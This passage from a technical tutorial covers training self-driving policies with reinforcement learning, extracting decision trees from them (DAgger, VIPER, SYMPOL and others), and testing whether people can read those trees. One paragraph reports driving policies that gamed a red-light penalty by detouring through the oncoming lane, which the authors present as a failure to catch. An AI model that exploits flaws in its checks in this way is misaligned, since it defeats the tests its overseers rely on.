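SafeDQN's two million training steps are few by current standards. The largest projects now use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulation. The surrounding traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to program the other drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human examples. The simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. According to Apple's summary of the paper, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

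Smaller projects no longer need much hardware. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports training for 1.5 billion steps in about nine hours on a single graphics processor with PufferDrive, a fast simulator.

A policy that drives well among copies of itself may not drive well among people. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and trains the policy to stay close to a model of human driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found this difference in policies they trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They staged 63 encounters in which two cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, so the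 cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority.

Their policies also scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on a standard test in the CARLA simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were ten times smaller and, unlike Gigaflow's, had not trained on CARLA maps, so this gap does not show that self-play itself is unreliable.

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve large models that have already learned to drive from examples. *FocusDrive* (2026) applies it to a vision-language model, which processes images and text. The model proposes several plans for the same scene, and a program scores each for collision avoidance, road compliance, time to collision, comfort and progress. Training then makes the higher-scoring plans in the group more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*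 (2026) adds the Lagrangian method to it.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that training large camera-based models entirely by reinforcement learning still takes too much compute, and uses a form of imitation instead.

### Failures and how to recognise them

An over-cautious policy can avoid collisions but fail at its driving task. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) placed a car behind two slow vehicles on a highway. To overtake, the car first had to slow down and change lane behind one of them. A standard algorithm produced a policy with no collisions and no successful overtakes.

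The reward favoured overtaking, since the reward for speed was about seven times higher at 15 m/s than when following at 10.5 m/s. But overtaking first required several steps of lower reward, and the car never learned to do it in training. When the researchers added recorded runs of a simple rule-based controller to the training, the car always overtook but crashed in 5% of tests. They removed these crashes by also keeping the policy close to the controller early in training.

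A low crash rate combined with low speed or few completed tasks is a sign of an overly cautious policy. SafeDQN's merging result fits this pattern. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, so an average return of 5 suggests that the car seldom merged successfully. Such a policy might still pass verification, like the tree in the previous section that always brakes.

A policy can also learn to exploit flaws in its training simulator. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red light's stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. In early experiments, cars also took sharp bends at physically impossible speeds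 until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip.

The average reward does not reveal such tricks, because they increase it or leave it unchanged. The researchers found the red-light problem by testing in a second simulator and reviewing the violations one by one.

A policy can also have a high average return despite crashing often. In the roundabout, PPO had the highest return of the four algorithms in the table and also the highest crash rate, 18%. Its successful runs earned enough to outweigh the crashes. Crash rates therefore need to be reported separately, although even these can miss rare failures, as the cart-pole experiments in the first section showed.

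### What extraction needs from training

Extraction works best when the oracle provides Q-values, as a deep Q-network does. PPO provides action probabilities and an estimate of how good the state is. The probabilities show how likely the policy is to take each action, but not how much reward would be lost by taking a different one. SafeDQN's risk values could also help extraction concentrate on states where the wrong action is dangerous rather than merely slow.

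The oracle also needs experience of rare dangerous states. Without it, the oracle's actions and Q-values in those states are little more than guesses, which the tree would copy. Schmidt and colleagues made a random vehicle ahead of the car brake hard every three seconds and randomly varied other drivers' speeds. In early experiments, this noticeably improved safety.

Finally, the inputs should be features that a person can name. The overtaking policy of Zhang, Peng and colleagues receives 26 numbers, such as the car's speed and the relative positions of four other vehicles. Sisask and colleagues' policies receive nearly 1,200 numbers describing up to 63 objects and 200 pieces of road. Camera-based models receive pixels.

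Network size is less of an obstacle to extraction. Extraction needs only the network's outputs, so a larger network mainly makes it slower. The networks in SafeDQN have two layers of 256 nodes, those of Sisask and colleagues have about 600,000 parameters, and Gigaflow's has about six million.

Long lists of objects are harder to handle. A test such as "is the fifth object closer than 20 m?" means little if the fifth object is a parked car now and a cyclist a second later. One of the two Tartu networks also has a memory, so its action can depend on earlier observations, which a tree that tests only the current state does not receive. Both networks choose among 91 combinations of steering and acceleration every tenth of a second. A proof for ten seconds of driving would therefore have to cover 100 decisions, compared with ten in the car-following example.

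Engineers can reduce such inputs to a few summary features, like the distance to the nearest car in each lane and its closing speed. The tree then has less information than the oracle. The oracle may choose different actions in two situations with identical summaries, and the tree can copy only one of them.

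## Extracting a decision tree from the trained policy

The simplest way to extract a tree is to record only the oracle's driving and fit a tree to it. Farooq and Iqbal extracted their trees this way, from 100,000 state-action pairs.

The usual fitting algorithm is CART, short for "classification and regression trees". It starts with all recorded states in one group, tries the available features and thresholds, and keeps the test that splits the states into the two most uniform groups. A common measure of uniformity is the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each action in the group, so the index is zero when every state has the same action. CART then splits each group again until the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group becomes a leaf that outputs the group's most common action. The algorithm never revisits an earlier test, so it is fast but may miss the best tree.

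### Why copying recorded drives fails

Suppose the oracle always brakes early enough behind a slower car and settles 40 m behind it at the same speed. In the recordings, the gap is below 45 m only when the two speeds already match, so the recorded action at those gaps is always to hold speed. CART may therefore produce the rule "if the gap is below 45 m, hold speed", which fits the recordings perfectly. But if the tree brakes a second too late, the car may reach a gap of 44 m while still closing at 5 m/s. The tree then holds speed, and the car hits the one ahead about nine seconds later.

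*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how such errors compound. Suppose a copied policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over T steps, the number of mistakes can reach T²ε rather than Tε, because a mistake at any step can lead to unfamiliar states and so to mistakes at every later step. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to ten mistakes per run instead of 0.1. This is a worst case, but in some problems the loss does grow this fast.

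Recording more of the expert's behavior does not help if the new recordings resemble the old ones. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a person. Training on extra laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do right in front of one, and the policy trained on them often got stuck there.

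Querying the oracle on random states covers more situations but creates other problems. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues tried this on seven standard control tasks in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023). Some random states were physically impossible, and others never occurred in the oracle's runs, where its actions could be arbitrary. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the trees copied these arbitrary actions and performed worse.

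### DAgger

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm Ross and colleagues introduced, collects the missing states by letting the copy drive:

1. The oracle drives, and the program fits a first tree to the recorded states and actions.
2. The tree drives, mistakes included, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The program asks the oracle what it would have done in each of these states.
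4. It adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the tree that does best in validation tests.

In the example above, the first tree reaches the state with a 44 m gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s. The oracle labels it "brake", so the next tree must test closing speed to fit the data. This method suits a neural oracle because a program can query it in any state using almost no compute, whereas a human expert would have to judge thousands of situations they did not drive into themselves.

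In the racing game, 15 rounds of DAgger with about 1,000 examples each produced a policy that never fell off the track. Engelhardt and colleagues found a similar benefit for trees. They compared recordings of the oracle, random states and an iterative method much like DAgger, using 30,000 examples for each. Only the iterative method solved all seven tasks with trees of at most ten levels, but it took about ten times as long as using the oracle's recordings, mainly because the program had to test many trees in every round.

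### How VIPER weights the examples

DAgger treats every wrong action as equally bad. VIPER keeps DAgger's loop but gives each state a weight based on how much a mistake there could cost:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V and Q are the oracle's values, and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is therefore the loss from taking the worst action once and then following the oracle again. The full algorithm works as follows:

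1. **Sampling.** The oracle drives in the first round and the latest tree in each later round, for M runs per round.
2. **Aggregation.** The program labels every visited state with the oracle's action and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. **Resampling.** It draws a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. **Tree fitting.** CART fits a tree to this new set.
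5. **Selection.** After N rounds, the program compares all N trees in validation runs and returns the best.

The weights can differ widely, as the first section's car-following policy shows. At 30 m/s, 14 m behind a car driving at 20 m/s, the policy brakes. Braking has a Q-value of 6.5 and the worst action has one of −97.0, so the weight is 103.5. On an empty road at the same speed, the policy holds its speed and earns 9.0 points in three seconds. The worst action there is to brake, after which the car speeds up again and earns 8.1 points, so the weight is only 0.9.

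Now suppose the data contain 98 ordinary states with a weight of 0.1, in which the oracle accelerates, and 2 critical states with a weight of 50, in which it brakes. The critical states make up 2% of the data. Their expected share of the resampled set is

(2 × 50) / (98 × 0.1 + 2 × 50) = 100 / 109.8 ≈ 91%.

If a small tree has to put all 100 states in one leaf, ordinary CART labels the leaf "accelerate", the most common action. After resampling, the most common action is "brake", so the tree is wrong in 98 states instead of 2. However, these mistakes lose at most 9.8 points in total instead of up to 100. A larger tree can add a test that separates the two groups, and the weights make CART more likely to use that test early.

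Resampling by weight only repeats critical states that are already in the data, so it cannot help with a hazard that neither the oracle nor any tree has met. The weight also assumes the worst action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. For example, when another car is alongside, changing lane may cause a crash, while braking and holding speed are about equally good. That state gets a high weight, so the tree may use extra tests to choose between braking and holding speed.

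Finally, computing the weights requires Q-values. For oracles without them, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the oracle assigns to each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the difference between the network's two highest action scores. With either substitute, a state can get a high weight merely because the network is almost certain about a harmless lane choice.

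### The performance bound and its limit

Let J be the expected total cost of a run, defined as the negative of the total reward. The theorem behind VIPER states that, with high probability, at least one of the N policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(oracle) + T·ε + Õ(1).

Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the lowest average weighted error that any single policy of the permitted type could achieve on the states visited across all rounds. The last term omits constants and logarithmic factors. The required number of rounds grows with the square of T.

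DAgger's corresponding bound has u·T·ε in place of T·ε, where ε counts unweighted errors and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. In cart-pole, one wrong action can let the pole fall and lose all later reward. This makes u proportional to T, so the bound grows with T² again. In VIPER's bound, ε already weights each mistake by the reward it loses, so the bound is tighter if the policy is accurate in critical states, even if it makes many harmless mistakes elsewhere.

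However, the theorem does not cover decision trees. It assumes a learning algorithm whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Such algorithms exist for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but the loss of a decision tree is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm with the required guarantee exists for trees. They use CART instead, which makes VIPER a heuristic, though the theorem is still a good reason to use the weights. Even a valid bound would limit only the average reward lost relative to the oracle, not the number of collisions.

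### What VIPER achieved

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on the original Atari Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. They described the state of the game with seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, and ran VIPER for 80 rounds of ten games each. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
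| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Winning the last point took six times as many nodes as reaching 20 points. Because of the difference in size, verifying the effect of small changes to a state, as in the first section, took 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's perfect tree and under 3 seconds for VIPER's.

For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) achieved a perfect score of 200. An older method that trains a tree without an oracle reached 104.3 after 200,000 runs. The half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was much harder because its joints need continuously varying forces. The extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

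Later studies found that VIPER had a smaller advantage over DAgger. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with a version of DAgger on trees of at most eight levels. In a harder version of cart-pole that lasts 500 steps, VIPER averaged 480 and DAgger 476. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, VIPER did slightly worse. By contrast, an independent reproduction of Bastani and colleagues' work found that VIPER's changes to DAgger improved performance.

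The benefit of weighting probably depends on the task. In Pong, most actions hardly matter while the ball is moving away from the paddle, so a tree can save many nodes by ignoring those moments. Driving also has periods when actions matter little, which suggests that weighting should help there too, but none of these experiments involved traffic.

The reproduction also shows that the results depend heavily on the oracle. Training a network to play perfectly was surprisingly difficult even for the simplified Pong game, and the extracted tree was considerably larger than the original.

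### Choosing the form of the tree

A tree with d levels of tests can have up to 2ᵈ leaves. A deeper tree can copy the policy more closely but gives the solver more cases to check. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) increased the maximum depth of VIPER trees until performance stopped improving, which happened at depth 8 for the 200-step cart-pole, 20 for LunarLander and 30 for Pong. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees of up to 1,024 leaves matched their oracles on most tasks but fell well short on two simulated robots, including the half-cheetah. This fits the earlier result, since a binary tree of 9,757 nodes has 4,879 leaves.

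A practical approach is to extract trees of several depths and keep the smallest one that drives well enough. Engineers can then remove redundant tests without changing any of the tree's actions. For example, "gap below 20 m?" is redundant on a branch where the gap is already below 15 m.

**Axis-aligned or oblique splits.** An ordinary test splits the state space along a boundary parallel to an axis. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so its boundary can slope.

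Many driving rules have sloping boundaries. Suppose the oracle brakes when the gap is less than the distance the car travels in two seconds, which is 20 m at 10 m/s and 60 m at 30 m/s. One oblique test, gap − 2 × speed < 0, expresses this rule exactly. An axis-aligned tree must approximate the slope with steps. To stay within 5 m of the correct distance at all speeds up to 30 m/s, it needs six steps, which take 11 tests. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of tests.

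In experiments by Engelhardt and colleagues, oblique trees solved LunarLander at depth 2, while axis-aligned trees did not solve it even at depth 10. The comparison is somewhat biased towards oblique trees, because their results varied so much that the researchers trained ten each time and kept the best. Oblique tests are also harder to interpret. The single test that solved cart-pole uses a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, which has no direct physical meaning.

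Engineers can often get the same benefit by adding a meaningful feature, such as the time gap (distance divided by speed). An axis-aligned tree can then test whether the time gap is below 2 s. For a moving car, the solver can avoid the division by using the equivalent linear condition "distance below 2 × speed".

**Constant or linear leaves.** A leaf usually contains one fixed action, which suits a behaviour planner that chooses among a few manoeuvres. For continuous actions such as acceleration, a leaf can instead contain a linear formula, so that the car brakes harder as the closing speed rises. Without such formulas, the tree needs many leaves to approximate smooth changes. Bastani and colleagues used linear leaves to make the cart-pole settle upright instead of merely not falling over. The tree had only three nodes, but they had to extract it from a conventional controller because their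 neural policy did not settle this way.

**Mixtures of trees.** MoËT, the method of Vasic and colleagues, combines several trees, called experts, with a gate that selects which to use. The gate calculates a linear score for each expert. In the version intended for verification, the action comes only from the expert with the highest score. With two experts, this is the same as one oblique test at the top and an ordinary tree on each side.

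Training uses data from VIPER's loop and alternates between the experts and the gate. The program calculates each expert's responsibility for every example from the gate's current output for that expert and how well the expert predicts the action. It then fits each expert's tree, using the responsibilities as weights, and adjusts the gate to match them.

The best MoËT policy scored over 260 in LunarLander, compared with about 215 for the best VIPER tree and 191 for the oracle. But adding experts slows verification. Checking ten steps of cart-pole took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected verification time more than their depth did.

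### Training the tree directly

Extraction can lose performance because training optimizes the network, but the car then uses the tree. Some methods avoid this by training the tree itself with reinforcement learning. Neural networks learn through many small changes to their weights, guided by a gradient that shows which changes increase the reward. This is difficult to do with a tree because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the recorded decisions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

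SYMPOL, introduced by Marton and colleagues, works around this problem. For each test in the tree, it stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When choosing an action, it uses only the highest-scoring feature at each test and a strict yes-or-no comparison. When calculating the gradient, it treats these abrupt choices as smooth. The policy is therefore an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training and needs no conversion at the end. PPO, described in the previous section, updates the tree. A neural network estimates how good each state is during training, but the finished policy does not use it.

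Training a tree this way is less stable than training a network, because changing the top test can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training progresses and averages each update over more examples. When updates were not averaged over more examples, its normalised score fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

The table shows average scores from the study by Marton and colleagues. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative. They did not apply VIPER to the pendulum task, which has continuous actions.

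| Policy | Cart-pole, 500 steps | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 241 | −191 |
| SYMPOL tree | 500 | −57 | −323 |
| DAgger tree, depth 5 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 |
| DAgger tree, depth 8 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| VIPER tree, depth 8 | 480 | −169 | – |

SYMPOL's trees were also small, averaging 50.5 nodes, compared with 291.6 for DAgger trees of depth 8. But SYMPOL's LunarLander score is far below 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. Engelhardt and colleagues extracted oblique trees that passed this threshold at depth 2, and Vasic and colleagues passed it with deeper VIPER trees. The comparison therefore shows that SYMPOL has an advantage over small axis-aligned trees, not over extraction in general.

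A second direct method, DTPO, repeatedly improves a tree using standard tree-fitting techniques. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found it competitive with VIPER. In 4 of their 17 test environments, one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

Direct training is better when the tree has to be small and axis-aligned, or when engineers expect to keep training it after verification finds a fault. Extraction is better when a network already drives well and a larger or oblique tree is acceptable. It also separates learning to drive, which is hard, from fitting a tree, which is easier. Marton and colleagues tested SYMPOL on control tasks and small grid worlds, so its performance in traffic is unknown. Direct training also does not guarantee that a tree is safe. The six cart-pole trees that König and colleagues could not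 prove safe for 200 steps all came from SYMPOL.

### Judging an extracted tree

Studies often report label agreement, or fidelity, the share of states in which the tree chooses the same action as the oracle. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, calculated it on 20,000 recorded examples not used for training. Agreement is easy to measure but can be very misleading.

In the example with 98 ordinary and 2 critical states, a tree that is wrong only in the critical states agrees with the policy in 98% of states but may lose 100 points. A tree that is wrong in 20 ordinary states agrees in 80% but loses at most 2 points.

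Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The oracle goes left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the far right. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, even though it agrees with the oracle in every state except the one where it should turn. Always going right earns nearly as much as the oracle, despite disagreeing with it in almost every state.

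Agreement also depends on which states the program tests. If they all come from the oracle's runs, they leave out states that only the tree reaches, such as the 44 m gap in the first example. Perfect agreement is not the goal if the oracle has faults. Engelhardt and colleagues found that their best trees matched or beat the oracle's average score in six of seven tasks, and they suggest that simpler policies may generalise better.

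A better test is to let the tree drive and report its crash rate, completed trips and average reward separately. The final test of the chosen tree needs new runs, because selection favours trees that were lucky. Suppose VIPER produces 80 trees that each crash in 1% of runs, and the program tests each tree 50 times. About 48 of them will have no crashes, and the program may well choose one of these, which would then appear never to crash. For driving, it also makes sense to select by crash rate before reward.

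To find where the tree loses reward, engineers can calculate V(s) − Q(s, a) for each state it visits, where a is the tree's action. With exact Q-values, the expected sum of these losses over a run equals the difference in total reward between the oracle and the tree. Sorting the states by loss shows which mistakes matter most. Because the network's Q-values are unreliable in rare states, engineers should also start test runs from known dangerous situations, such as a sudden cut-in, and check what happens.

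## Checking whether people can understand the tree

A tree that drives well may be too complicated to check by reading. "Readable" can refer to at least four abilities, and a person may have one without the others. The table illustrates them with the car-following tree from the first section, which brakes only when the gap is below 15 m.

| Ability | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | At a gap of 20 m and a speed of 25 m/s, the car will accelerate | passengers and test drivers |
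| Explain one decision | The car held its speed because the gap was not below 15 m and the speed was not below 30 m/s | accident investigators |
| Find a fault | At gaps of 15 m or more, the tree ignores closing speed | engineers and assessors |
| Change the policy safely | Remove this fault without causing another | engineers |

An accident investigator starts from one recorded situation and needs to know which tests led to the action and what would have changed it. The path through the tree shows both, but not why the threshold is 15 m. An assessor judges a system that someone else built, so a fault could be anywhere in the tree. Engineers have to both find and correct faults.

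Correcting a fault is harder than it looks, even in a tree with four leaves. In the crash described in the first section, the car drives at 30 m/s and starts 20 m behind another at 15 m/s. Raising the threshold from 15 m to 25 m prevents this crash, but a car that starts 26 m behind still holds its speed for the first second and then brakes too late. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people can explain and edit the trees it extracts from neural oracles, which is useful, but an edit that is easy to make can still be unsafe.

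### What user studies have measured

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs), which learn directly by reinforcement learning and can have short linear formulas in their leaves. In an online survey, 34 people calculated the outputs of three driving models by hand: an ICCT, a paragraph of rules taken from an ICCT, and a neural network. Participants saw each model three times with different inputs and calculated two outputs each time, one for acceleration and one for changing lane.

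They got more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They also took less time with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated them more interpretable (p < 0.001 for both). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

This task measures whether people can follow a calculation, which they could do even if the features had meaningless names. Some participants also saw a picture of the traffic situation, but it did not make their answers more accurate. If the task had required them to understand the driving, the picture should have helped. Scores did not improve with practice either, and were highest on the first attempt. The researchers suggest that participants grew tired or that the first questions were easier.

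*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports an experiment in which people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted what a car would do. Each participant watched a one-minute video of a car on a highway that ended when the car reached the finish line or crashed. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options, including "none of the above". They did the same tasks with and without an explanation of the policy, so the researchers could measure how much the explanation helped.

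Participants understood the policy better with a decision tree but rated explanations in ordinary language as more usable. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) appears to describe the same experiment. The formats included a tree, text generated from the tree and a program of if-else statements. All three expressed the same policy, so asking people which format they prefer is a poor way to find out which one they understand.

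Other studies examine explanations of single decisions. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Omeiza and colleagues used trees to answer "why", "why not" and "what if" questions about driving situations, which are the questions an accident investigator would ask. Their evaluation with people found that this made automated vehicles more intelligible and accountable. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants directed a simulated car through a city with the help of suggestions and explanations. The explanations justified the suggested route, not the way the car drove.

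Together, these experiments are reasonable evidence that people can follow a small tree and use it to predict a car's actions. They do not show that people can find a hidden fault or change a policy safely, which are the abilities that matter most to engineers and assessors.

### Where readability is only assumed

Many papers infer from a model's form that people can read it. In an earlier paper on ICCTs, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues argue that engineers can use a tree to check unusual cases, spot anomalies and edit thresholds. They illustrate this with a tree that lands a spacecraft, but do not measure how well engineers perform these tasks. The later user study did not test this either.

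Other papers count nodes or leaves. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object that the total number of nodes cannot fully measure how hard it is for a person to work out one action, because the person does not read the whole tree to do so. They distinguish this effort from that of reading the entire policy. As substitutes for human effort, they measure how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the policy occupies.

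They extracted about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, from neural oracles. Before comparing the policies, they rewrote each one as a simple Python program that performs one operation after another, so that the results wouldn't depend on how efficiently the software ran each type of model.

Trees were easier to understand than networks when judged by computing time, but a network could be easier to understand than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small network in LunarLander and a tree in Pong.

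The researchers checked their method against earlier user studies, which found, for example, that people understand trees more easily than equations. The results agreed, which is encouraging, but their own experiments had no human participants. People find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, although a computer does both about equally easily. Neither measure shows whether a reader would notice a dangerous threshold.

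### One readable path in a very large tree

Size affects some of the four abilities much more than others. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah robot had 4,879 leaves. If the tree were balanced, a person could explain any decision by reading at most 13 tests. But reading every path at one minute each would take about 81 hours.

Even then, the reader would have checked only individual decisions, but crashes often result from several decisions in a row. The half-cheetah tree has nearly 24 million possible pairs of consecutive leaves, and a crash may involve more than two leaves.

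Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that end users may find larger trees difficult, although experts can still verify them and interpret parts of them. They also say it is unclear how interpretability relates to depth and leaf formulas, so there is no established size below which a tree counts as readable.

### Pruning branches the policy rarely uses

Engineers can shrink a finished tree by removing parts that hardly affect its performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes a method that works as follows:

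1. The program runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node.
2. It removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. It runs the smaller tree and measures the average reward.
4. If the reward has fallen too far, it rejects the change, splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.
5. It stops when it cannot remove anything else without breaking the reward limit.

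The program records every accepted change and its effect on the reward, so an assessor can trace how the tree became smaller. In cart-pole, one step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 on average and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, still above the threshold of 200. An intermediate tree with 116 leaves scored only 137.9. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in score between trees of different sizes mean little.

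Pruning the tree this way is risky for driving because the branches that handle emergencies may be among the least visited. Suppose a branch prevents a crash in one run out of 2,000, and a crash lowers the reward by 100 points. Removing that branch lowers the average reward by only 0.05 points, which a reward test would almost certainly not detect. Engineers therefore have to verify the pruned tree, even if they already verified the larger one.

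### Giving up a limited amount of performance

Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that guarantees a limit on the loss. It needs a complete model of the task as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. From this, it calculates the best achievable value V, such as the highest probability of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. It then searches for a small tree that satisfies

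|V(tree) − V| ≤ ε,

where both values apply to a given start state and the user chooses ε. The tool calculates the tree's actual value before returning it, so it can try drastic simplifications and discard any that break the limit.

In one example, a robot crosses a grid on a hillside and has a 10% chance of sliding south at each step. An earlier version of the tool needed 33 nodes to represent the best policy. The new version reduced this to 21 without any loss, partly by ignoring states that the best policy never reaches. With ε = 0.001, five nodes were enough. Under this policy, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the border, then down. This is slightly riskier than the best policy because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up.

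In 23 of 38 benchmark tasks, the tool's trees were at most half the size of its strongest competitor's. With ε = 0.01, nearly half the tasks needed only one node, meaning the policy could always prefer the same action.

Even a small ε can allow too many collisions. If V is the probability of completing a run without a crash, ε = 0.001 allows one extra crash in 1,000 runs. The guarantee also applies to only one start state, while a driving specification usually covers many. It would be safer to allow imprecision only in goals such as travel time and to prove collision avoidance separately.

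### Splitting the explanation into levels

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides a large explanation into smaller trees. The method explains a shield, which blocks actions whose risk of breaking the specification exceeds a chosen limit. It has three levels:

- Level 1 classifies the current state. In a *safe* state every action is acceptable, in a *critical* state only some are, and in a *dangerous* state none is. In an *unsafe* state, the car has already broken the specification.
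- Level 2 explains which actions the shield allows in one group of critical or dangerous states.
- Level 3 shows how a blocked action could lead to a violation, even if the car behaved as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose the car is 4 m from an obstacle and the proposed action is to keep its speed. Level 1 classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 m. Level 2 allows only braking at distances below 5 m. Level 3 shows that keeping the speed would reduce the distance to 2 m, after which even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

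The researchers tested the method on a simulated highway where the shield enforced a distance of 20 m. The table gives the number of entries in the shield's original lookup table and the number of nodes in each tree.

| Highway task | Lookup table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
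| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

In the largest task, the first two levels have about 102 nodes for any one situation, compared with 555 in the single tree. This helps an investigator more than an assessor, who would have to read the Level 2 trees for every group of critical and dangerous states. The trees explain only why the shield blocks an action, not why the driving policy chose one of the permitted actions. The researchers measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work.

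### Readable tests need readable features

A small tree may explain very little if its features have no clear meaning. For example, the test "feature 37 below 0.42", where feature 37 is a value inside a camera network, is easy to calculate, but a reader learns nothing about traffic from it. Kinská and colleagues note that how easy a tree is to understand depends on the complexity of its tests as well as its size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* points out that a larger tree with clearer features may be easier to read than a smaller one.

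The usual solution is to restrict the tree to physical quantities. Paleja and colleagues did this for a simulated section of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Their policy received 19 numbers: the car's position along the road, its lateral position, its speed, and the distance and speed of the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of four lanes. An engineer can measure all of these and judge whether a threshold is sensible.

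But a test in physical units can still be hard to interpret. In another of their tasks, the policy received the positions and speeds of all vehicles on a ring road. The position of one vehicle means little without the position of the car that has to react to it, so the gap between them is a better feature. The number of features also matters. When Kohler and colleagues used properties of each task to predict how long its policies took to choose an action, the number of state features was by far the most important predictor. None of their small policies solved Seaquest, a video game they described with 180 features.

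Even when the features are restricted, the system may still need an unreadable neural network to calculate distances from camera images. If the network outputs a gap of 40 m when the true gap is 20 m, the tree correctly explains a decision that was based on the wrong distance. An investigator therefore needs the recorded feature values and the original sensor data as well as the tree.

### A test for a team's own tree

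A team can test all four abilities with people who did not help build the tree, ideally engineers, assessors and investigators who would use it. Participants need the tree and a definition of every feature, including its unit.

1. Show short simulated clips and ask what the car will do next, first without the tree and then with it. Use new clips of similar difficulty the second time, and include rare hazards and states close to a threshold. With three possible actions, guessing gives about one correct answer in three.
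2. Show a recorded decision and ask which tests led to it. Then ask for the smallest change in one feature that would have changed the action. A program can calculate the correct answer.
3. Plant a fault in several copies of a tree that has passed verification, for example by shifting a threshold or swapping the actions of two leaves. Use the solver to confirm that each fault breaks the specification. Mix these copies with unchanged ones, set a time limit, and count both the faults found and the false alarms.
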